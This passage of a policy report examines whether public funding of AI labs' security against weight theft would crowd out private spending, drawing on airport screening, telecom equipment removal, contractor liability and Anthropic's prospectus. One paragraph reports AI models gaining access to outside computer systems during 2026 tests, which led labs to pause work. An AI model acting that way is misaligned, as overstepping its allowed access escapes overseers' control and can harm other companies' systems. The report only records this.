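| $305 million | The airlines' consultant, after the 2009 ruling | Screening passengers and property |
| $420 million | TSA's consultant, after the 2009 ruling | Screening passengers and property |

Some of the fall from $1 billion to $319 million has an innocent explanation. The trade association told GAO that its figure was a "best guess" that covered more than screening, and GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) found no documents to support it. The airlines' accounting systems had never tracked screening separately. But the omissions in their reports to TSA mostly lowered the reported costs. GAO estimated that airports had charged the airlines $66 million for police officers linked to the checkpoints, while the airlines had reported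 $1.5 million. The airlines replied that the information was hard to get and that they were still paying for the police. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *Review of the TSA Collection of Aviation Security Service Fees* (2006) also found serious problems with the accuracy of the cost data.

The government had budgeted for airline payments that never came. A White House spokesman told The Washington Times (2004) that every budget since the takeover had counted on $750 million a year.

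TSA raised the fees to match GAO's estimate, and the airlines sued. The D.C. Circuit sided with them in 2009 because GAO had included the cost of screening people without tickets, who could still walk to the gate in 2000. TSA then hired a consultant, who estimated $420 million, and the court accepted that figure. Kavanaugh (2011), in *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Transportation Security Administration*, observed that before the attacks the airlines had reason to overstate their screening costs, so that the government would share the cost or demand less of them. Once the fee depended on those past costs, they benefited from a lower figure. A dissenting judge thought TSA had wrongly ignored an official estimate of how many people were screened. That estimate was more than double TSA's and would have lowered the fee.

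The fee brought in an average of $373 million a year from 2004 to 2013. Airlines that started flying after 2000 never owed it, and TSA could not collect the shares of airlines that had closed. Congress abolished the fee starting in October 2014 and raised more from passengers instead. A notice in the Federal Register (2014) describes the result as a shift of the burden from the industry to the government.

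The airlines' contribution shrank and then disappeared, yet by the usual measure crowding out was low. In 2004 TSA had more than $3.1 billion for screening, about seven times GAO's estimate of $448 million for 2000. The airlines paid $129 million less than GAO thought they had spent before, which is around 5 percent of the new money from passengers and taxpayers. Losing the full $448 million would still be only about 14 percent of $3.1 billion. True displacement was probably higher, because the FAA would surely have made the airlines spend more after the attacks if the government had not taken over screening.

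Airlines still collect the passenger fee for TSA and still dispute it. Bloomberg Law's *Spirit Airlines Must Remit Canceled Flight Security Fees to TSA* (2026) reported that in April 2026 an appeals court held that Spirit Airlines had broken the law by keeping the fees of travelers who canceled. A week later, another court upheld TSA's finding that Frontier Airlines owed it unpaid fees, in an opinion by Judge Kelly (2026).

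Blame for poor screening moved from the airlines to TSA along with the work. In 2015 reporters learned that undercover federal testers had got fake weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government removed the agency's acting head, and few people blamed the airlines. Low pay is now TSA's problem as well. According to FEDweek, a commission the agency created called pay "a key issue" in its trouble hiring and keeping screeners. The 2015 tests do not show that federal screeners were worse than the private screeners they replaced, since testers in the two periods used different methods.

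### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Many small American telephone and internet carriers built their networks with cheap equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that China might use such equipment to spy. A law signed in 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission to reimburse carriers for removing it. The program at first covered only equipment obtained by August 2018. Congress later moved the date to June 2020, so carriers that had kept buying long after the warning could also claim reimbursement.

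Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 to reimburse carriers. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. The FCC could promise carriers only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Carriers with no more than two million customers were then promised their full approved costs and given a new deadline of May 8, 2026.

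By June 2026, these carriers had certified the work complete on 53 of their 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). Most of the remaining projects got extensions.

The jump after full funding suggests that many carriers had waited for public money before finishing. But many had started some of the work by early 2023, and Industrial Cyber's *FCC’s Reimbursement Program shows progress in removing national security risks from communication* quotes the FCC praising continued progress while the program was still short of funds. The number of finished projects also understates progress, because a network with one old antenna left counts as incomplete.

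Uncertainty about the rest of the federal money may have held small rural carriers back as much as a lack of cash for new networks did. By late May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had originally provided in 2020. But carriers file claims after doing the work, and each had its own funding limit. A carrier promised 40 percent of its costs would have been rash to order equipment for its whole network.

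The program's rules gave carriers little reason to hurry. In 2020 the FCC required carriers to remove the equipment only if Congress paid for it. Each carrier had a year to finish, starting when its first payment arrived, and could get more time if the delay was not its fault. After the program was fully funded, carriers reported other reasons for delay. Of those reporting in spring 2026, about 35 percent had trouble getting equipment, 15 percent were short of workers, 15 percent blamed the weather, and 11 percent had problems with permits or access to sites. In an August 2026 notice, the FCC (2026) was still reminding carriers with extensions to file progress reports.

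The carriers kept control of their networks, while the FCC inspected their sites and checked their invoices against a list of normal prices. A carrier that breaks the rules and fails to correct the violation must repay everything. The FCC judged less than a tenth of one percent of payments improper. When one company refused to let inspectors in, the FCC proposed a fine of $14,000. Although these checks can stop a company from inflating its bill, they cannot make it start early.

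The carriers faced little legal trouble or public blame for delays. The FCC's first report to Congress in 2023 listed lack of money first among the obstacles, which directed attention to Congress. A lab with a federal promise to pay for SL5 could make the same excuse whenever funding fell short, but the excuse would be weaker because a frontier lab can raise money and a rural carrier often cannot. The recipient most like a lab is Level 3, part of the large telecommunications company Lumen. The FCC could offer it only 29.79 percent of its approved costs, and Level 3's deadline is May 2027, more than six years after Congress first provided funds.

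A fixed deadline would make it harder to wait for the next appropriation. A funder could also promise to reimburse work that labs do before the program opens, so that they lose nothing by acting early.

### Designs that the government approved

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that military suppliers could escape liability for design defects, and it sent the case back to the appeals court to apply the new rule.

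The government contractor defense, as lawyers call it, protects a supplier against a claim of faulty design on three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, started from the government's own immunity. People generally cannot sue the federal government over a policy judgment, such as how to balance a helicopter's safety against its performance. He reasoned that if they could sue the manufacturer for the same choice, manufacturers would refuse the work or raise their prices, and the government would end up paying. The dissenters objected that the Court had invented a protection that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact.

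The duty to warn matters most for moral hazard. Without it, Scalia wrote, a supplier would have some reason to keep quiet about a danger, since it might lose the contract by giving a warning but would face no penalty for silence. The duty covers only what the supplier actually knows, so a supplier can still gain by not checking thoroughly for dangers.

The defense also applies only if the government made the decision at issue. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders helicopters by model number. If they happen to have a dangerous hatch, the manufacturer gets no protection, because nobody in government chose that hatch. A lab would be in the same position if an agency bought access to its model and accepted the lab's usual security. It would have a better case if federal engineers had specified how to isolate the network that held the weights. Boyle concerned military equipment, and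 courts have disagreed about how far the defense extends to services such as guarding or monitoring.

### The SAFETY Act and the Las Vegas shooting

After 2001, some companies hesitated to sell anti-terrorism products because one failure could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers them two levels of protection for products and services that the Department of Homeland Security approves. At the lower level, the seller's liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. At the higher level, courts also presume that the government contractor defense applies, even if the seller never sold anything to the government. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application.

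This makes the defense much easier to claim than it was in Boyle. The department reviews a design the seller has already chosen, whereas in Boyle the protection depended on the government's own choice. The review keeps out products that don't work, so the Act resembles the safe harbors described earlier. Its weakness is that the seller may let standards slip after approval, although approval expires after some years and the department can review it again.

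MGM Resorts invoked the Act after a gunman in its Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a concert crowd on October 1, 2017, killing 58 people. Two more died of their wounds years later. MGM also owned the concert site, where its security contractor had the department's higher level of approval. In July 2018 MGM asked federal courts to declare that it owed the victims nothing, which required suing more than 1,000 of them. MGM argued that the Act allows suits only against the seller of an approved service and therefore protects the seller's customers.

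The public was furious, and people called for a boycott of MGM's hotels. No court decided whether the Act applied, and the Secretary of Homeland Security never declared the shooting an act of terrorism, which the Act requires. MGM and its insurers eventually agreed to pay $800 million, of which the insurers covered about $751 million. The insurers' share explains why MGM could afford to settle, so the settlement does not prove that the Act failed. But MGM's attempt to use a government approval to avoid liability brought it more blame.

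### Officials' email in Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft hosted the email on a service that the agencies paid for and that the government had authorized through FedRAMP, its program for checking the security of cloud services.

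The hackers had obtained a digital signing key from 2016, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for government accounts too. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it never built an alarm for keys that were too old. The State Department discovered the break-in itself, using detailed activity logs that Microsoft charged extra for.

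The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated the intrusion. In its 2024 report, the board called the intrusion "preventable," listed a series of errors by Microsoft, and said the company's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving up for months an inaccurate public explanation of how the hackers got the key. The board recommended changes to FedRAMP as well, but it placed the blame on the company. The federal officials on the board had some reason to stress Microsoft's mistakes over the government's. Still, Microsoft controlled the key and the software, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

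No American regulator is known to have fined Microsoft for the theft, and agencies kept buying its services. Yet the company announced in May 2024 that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on security. That September it said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its security program. The figure is Microsoft's own. A separate Russian break-in, disclosed in January 2024, also added to the pressure. Still, the case suggests that blame can make a rich technology company spend more on security even when it faces little threat of legal liability.

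But labs may not get a similar investigation of their own breaches, because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

### Which companies escaped responsibility

| Case | Who paid for security | Who controlled it | Legal liability | Public blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening after 2001 | Passengers and taxpayers, with airlines contributing until 2014 | TSA | Congress limited the airlines' liability | Moved to TSA |
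| Huawei and ZTE removal | Government, for most carriers in full | Carriers | Little; excused delays extend the deadline | Fell partly on Congress for the shortage of money |
| Boyle | Government, through the price of the helicopter | Government approved the design | Supplier protected if it meets the three conditions | Little public attention |
| Las Vegas shooting | MGM | MGM and its contractor | MGM claimed protection, then settled for $800 million | Stayed with MGM and grew |
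| Microsoft email theft | Microsoft, from what its customers paid | Microsoft | No known fine | Stayed with Microsoft |

The public mostly blamed whoever controlled the security. The airlines escaped blame when federal employees took over the checkpoints, while Microsoft and MGM were still blamed because they ran the places where security failed. This agrees with the delegation experiment. The carriers are a partial exception, because they kept control but public money gave them an excuse for delay. Legal liability depended more on what Congress or the courts had decided to protect.

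Five companies or industries are too few to establish a rule, and all of these events became public because something went badly wrong or a lot of money was at stake. A firm that shared its security with the government and quietly avoided a theft would not prompt a court ruling or official inquiry. The 2001 attacks also changed airport security in so many other ways that the takeover's effect is impossible to isolate. Except for the airlines and Microsoft, the records contain more about who paid after a failure than about how careful anyone was before it.

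### A theft from a lab with government support

If spies stole the weights from a lab that had used a federal grant to secure its own data center, the lab would be in nearly the same position as Microsoft. It would still employ the staff and run the network, so customers and Congress would mostly blame the lab, and the grant might make them angrier. If the grant arrived late or fell short, the lab would have a better excuse, as the carriers did. A funder can weaken that excuse by stating in the contract what the lab must do even if no more money comes.

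Suppose instead that the lab had built the data center to precise federal specifications. Courts might then let the lab use the government contractor defense if the theft exploited the approved design and the lab had reported the weaknesses it knew about. They would probably be less willing to protect a lab that left an old access key active, because no official had approved that. The SAFETY Act probably wouldn't apply to a quiet theft by spies, which is unlikely to count as terrorism. It might apply later if someone used the stolen model in an attack, but only to security products or services that the Department of Homeland Security had approved beforehand.

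A facility that the government owned and guarded would relieve the lab of the most blame, much as TSA's takeover of the checkpoints did for the airlines. But the lab's employees would still write code and handle the weights inside the building. If one of them were a spy, the case could look more like Microsoft's.

People harmed by a model stolen from such a facility might have no one to recover damages from. The federal government is largely immune from suits over its policy judgments, and the lab could argue that it had followed instructions. Congress could also protect the lab in advance, as the Price-Anderson Act already does for contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories, the template for Nevo's data centers. To keep the lab careful, the contract would have to name the party responsible for each gate, key, employee check and software update, and require the lab to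 report weaknesses as soon as it found them. It should also guarantee an investigation by people who work for neither the lab nor the agency, and publication of as much of their report as secrecy allows. The contract should record the lab's audited security spending from before the program, because the airlines and TSA were still in court over the airlines' 2000 security costs more than ten years later.

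## What AI labs have said and done about paying for their own security

To avoid a dispute like the one between the airlines and TSA, a government that pays for AI labs' security would first have to find out how well protected the labs are, what they spend on security and what they would do without government money. Labs publish little about any of this, but Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published in October 2026, shows roughly what the company can afford and describes one occasion when it put security ahead of speed.

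### How far the labs have got

Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028. She therefore talks to the labs, but she gave no evidence for individual companies, and her estimate dates from May 2025. Gekker and colleagues estimated more recently that labs could reach SL3 in about a year, which suggests that the typical lab had still not finished SL3 in 2026.

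Some of the remaining gaps are cheap to close. Thiergart said that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, and that she expected labs to move the weights into data centers. A grant for that move would pay labs for something they were about to do.

At SL5, by contrast, money is only part of the difficulty. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry, and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. She also expects that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programs would reduce labs' productivity too much. A lab might turn down free federal vetting if it took many months and excluded engineers the lab could not replace. The program would then neither displace private spending nor add security.

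Thiergart also lists as an open question whether a lab could keep serving customers at SL5. If a lab had to withdraw its best models from sale, the lost revenue could soon exceed the cost of the data centers that Nevo proposes, and a construction grant would not replace that revenue.

She suggests rewarding labs that reach a given security level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Both would pay for results, but they would also make computing cheaper, which can make a disaster more likely in the model by Jensen and colleagues. A cash prize for reaching the same level would be safer.

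### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26, and the company's shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI has no equivalent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signaled that it will not list its shares.

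The table combines 2025 figures from the Los Angeles Times with 2026 figures from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Total operating costs for 2026 are the sum of revenue and the operating loss.

| Anthropic, $ billions | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Total operating costs | 12.7 | 17.0 |
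| Operating loss | 8.0 | 0.7 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which makes it look much poorer than it is. Accounting rules required it to record most of that loss because its obligations to investors who could convert their holdings into shares grew as the company became more valuable. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

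No frontier lab is known to have published its security budget, so any estimate is rough. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues surveyed spent 3 to 12 percent of their information technology budgets on security. The same share of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs would be about $0.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year. The true figure could be lower, because most of those costs pay for computing power, and a lab that doubles its computing power does not need to double its security spending. Even so, Anthropic may well spend enough on security that it could cut its own spending by the full amount of a federal grant of a few hundred million dollars.

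SL5 would cost far more. Ladish guessed that it might take a third of an AI company's budget. For Anthropic, that would have been about $5.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or eight times its operating loss, though the company's reserves could cover that for more than ten years. Ladish made his guess in early 2024, before computing bills grew so large, so a third is probably too high now.

Anthropic has already committed much of its future income. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, most of which it cannot cancel. If sales disappointed, Anthropic would still owe this money, but it could postpone security work at once. A grant that arrived in such a year would probably go to cover the shortfall, as federal money can in a state that is short of cash. The risk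 that grants replace a lab's own security spending could therefore rise sharply within a few months, even if a study in a good year had found no such effect.

Anthropic's growth shows how much the wording of a maintenance-of-effort rule matters. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, and its computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. If a lab that grew at this rate had spent $50 million on security in the earlier period, a rule that held its dollar spending constant would require $50 million in the later one. A rule that held security spending constant as a share of computing and infrastructure costs would require about $192 million, and one based on its share of revenue would require about $703 million.

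| What the rule holds constant | Minimum security spending a year later |
|---|---|
| The dollar amount | $50 million |
| Security's share of computing costs | $192 million |
| Security's share of revenue | $703 million |

The first rule would hardly constrain the lab, and the last might force it to spend more than it could use well. Of the three, the share of computing costs looks like the most sensible place to start negotiations.

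### What a theft would cost Anthropic

The lab in the earlier worked example stood to lose $5 billion from a theft and would spend $230 million a year on security. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, so $5 billion is about half a percent of its value. If news of a theft lowered that value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose about $48 billion. On the same breach curve, the lab's most profitable level of security spending would then be about $457 million a year, almost exactly the amount that was best for society in the example.

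This weakens but does not remove the case for publicly funding security at the largest labs. A theft would probably also do more harm to society now, because the models are more capable. Share prices respond only to thefts that investors hear about, and a foreign intelligence service will try to keep a theft secret. A listed lab may therefore have a strong reason to prevent breaches that would become public, but much less reason to prevent those that would stay secret.

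Anthropic's legal form could narrow the gap between its private loss and the social loss. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Its founders control just over half of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board. So outside shareholders would find it hard to force a cut in the security budget. But the law sets no amount that the company must spend for the benefit of outsiders. In thezvi's view, Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when writing for investors.

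Insurance would currently cover little of the loss. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. The warning is about harm from AI in general, and a stolen model is only one possible cause. Congress created the terrorism backstop because of a similar shortage of private cover, so the labs may one day ask for something like it.

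A liability cap would weaken Anthropic's incentive to prevent harm more now than it would have earlier. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its liability is already implicitly capped. When investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in 2025, a court award of $100 billion would have bankrupted it and left some victims unpaid. At a valuation of $965 billion, it could in principle pay the whole sum. As a lab becomes richer, a court could make it pay for more of the harm it causes, so a government promise to pay instead would do more to weaken its reason to prevent that harm.

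Rivals' carelessness can also reduce the value of a lab's own security. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If there were a 30 percent chance each year that some other lab would cause such a backlash, Anthropic's own care could prevent one only in the other 70 percent of cases, which would make that care 30 percent less valuable against this kind of loss. Public money that made the weakest labs safer would restore some of that value, much as in the case of two firms that can infect each other.

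### A model that waited for better security

Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had delayed pre-training (the first stage of building a model) for a new frontier system by more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic also warned in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

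The delay may have cost more than the safeguards. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. The company could have used most of that capacity to serve customers or run other experiments during the delay. But if just a tenth of it stood idle for a month, the waste would have been about $150 million.

This episode counts against the idea that labs protect their models only when someone else pays. It also supports part of the racing claim, because Anthropic could presumably have started training more than a month earlier if a public program had supplied those safeguards in advance. The lab behaved here like the cautious firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so an earlier start would not have been a sign of recklessness.

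The timing of the wait was sensible. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic had promised in 2025 to add security protections before it released any model that could help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical or biological weapons, or that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. But a spy can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, which may be months before its release, and better protection before pre-training covers that period.

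One delay at one lab is weak evidence, especially when the lab reported it shortly before selling shares. Companies list possible problems in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, and Anthropic also benefits from looking responsible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the same account but relies on the same filing, so it adds no independent support.

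Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted other work in 2026 after their models gained access to outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The labs were responding to what their own models had done, so these pauses are weaker evidence of how labs respond to foreign spies.

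Protecting models from theft still overlaps with containing them. Thiergart argues that labs should treat advanced AI models as a new kind of insider threat, and an isolated network built to stop thieves can also help contain a model. Labs already have strong reasons to pay for containment, because a model that breaks into another company's computers can bring lawsuits and bad publicity within days. Public money for isolated networks could therefore displace more private spending than it would if the networks only protected against espionage. An auditor would also struggle to say how much of a network's cost counts as protection against theft.

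### Former intelligence officers at the labs

Labs have begun to hire people with the kind of expertise that the proposals expect government to supply. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

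The labs have also tightened physical security. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps visitor meeting rooms separate from private ones. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that it would sweep its offices for hidden devices and build an in-house security team.

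Some of this spending followed known threats. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company fears outsiders will pressure employees to hand over sensitive data. But Anthropic's sweeps and Mahairas's appointment came well before the recent attention, so labs sometimes act before a scandal.

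These hires complicate the argument that government counterintelligence would displace almost nothing. A former CIA officer can design a program to detect spies among the staff, train managers and interview job applicants. If federal agencies did this work for free, a lab might let its team shrink. But the former officer can no longer search classified files for an applicant's name or follow a suspected foreign agent. Government help limited to those powers would displace little and would make the lab's team more useful by telling it whom to watch.

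The public may also be paying indirectly for the labs' new staff. Government agencies paid to train them, and whenever a lab hires a serving officer, an agency loses someone who could have worked on a public program for all the labs. A lab with $131.7 billion can easily outbid the CIA for staff. A program that depends on government experts would need to plan for this, for instance by lending officers to labs for fixed periods.

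### Requiring security instead of paying for it

If the largest labs can afford better protection, the government could require it and leave them to pay. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that set up these systems had concluded that market forces alone would not make companies careful enough.

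Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches for AI. The ratings are their own judgments.

| Approach | Labs covered | Expected security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Those that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
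| Voluntary cooperation with government | Those that take part | Low | Low |

Voluntary cooperation would include shared intelligence and wider access to government penetration testing and staff vetting, like the in-kind support in Nevo's plan. Mitch and colleagues expect it to strengthen security only in particular areas and only at participating labs, because labs wouldn't have to meet a standard. This is a reason to combine in-kind help with enforcement. Under their strictest approach, government testers would attack the labs' systems, and regulators could order repairs, impose rising penalties and suspend a lab's operations. These powers would make it hard for a lab to accept free testing and ignore the results.

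The second approach gives the government less leverage over some labs than others. An appeals court has upheld a Pentagon order blacklisting Anthropic, according to a report linked from Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*. A lab that cannot sell to the Pentagon has less to gain from qualifying as a federal supplier. Government sales may also matter little compared with private demand. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026.

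Enforced standards would not displace labs' own spending, but some companies could not afford to meet them. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms, and they advise fitting the requirements to each company's risk and capacity. Following that advice, a government might require a rich lab to pay for its own SL4 protection and subsidize only a smaller competitor. This would cost less than subsidizing every lab, but it might also keep a weaker lab in the race, which can make AI more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

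The study's ratings are less certain than the table suggests. Nobody has tried any of the four approaches at large scale on frontier labs, and a regulator would need skilled staff whom the labs are also trying to hire. The study is also not fully independent of the proposals for public money, because Nevo advised on its scope and methods.

### Signs that labs want to share the cost or the blame

Anthropic wrote in a draft of the prospectus that secure AI was "a collective responsibility and that the market will reward it". Calling security a collective responsibility could help justify asking others to pay, but the claim about the market implies that no subsidy is needed, because customers will pay more for secure products. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats the protection of its technology as "a matter of national importance". That could also help justify a request for public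 money, but the statement did not include one. Neither remark is good evidence that labs are trying to shift costs.

Some outsiders already hold the government partly responsible for protecting the labs. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). After a theft, a lab could quote such testimony in its defense even if it had never received federal money. A public program would strengthen this excuse by giving agencies specific duties they could fail to carry out, unless the contract listed the lab's duties just as clearly.

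Anthropic has been more explicit about what it will not do alone. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, it will slow development only as part of an industry-wide agreement, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. Its plans depend on using AI to speed up its own research, and it warns that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. Any time or money that a security program saved Anthropic would therefore probably go into faster development, unless the program set conditions or all the labs had agreed to slow down.

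The evaluators could also help a funder by checking whether new safeguards are in use and whether the lab has quietly cut others. They would need expertise in security as well as AI model behavior, and permission to report their findings to the funding agency.
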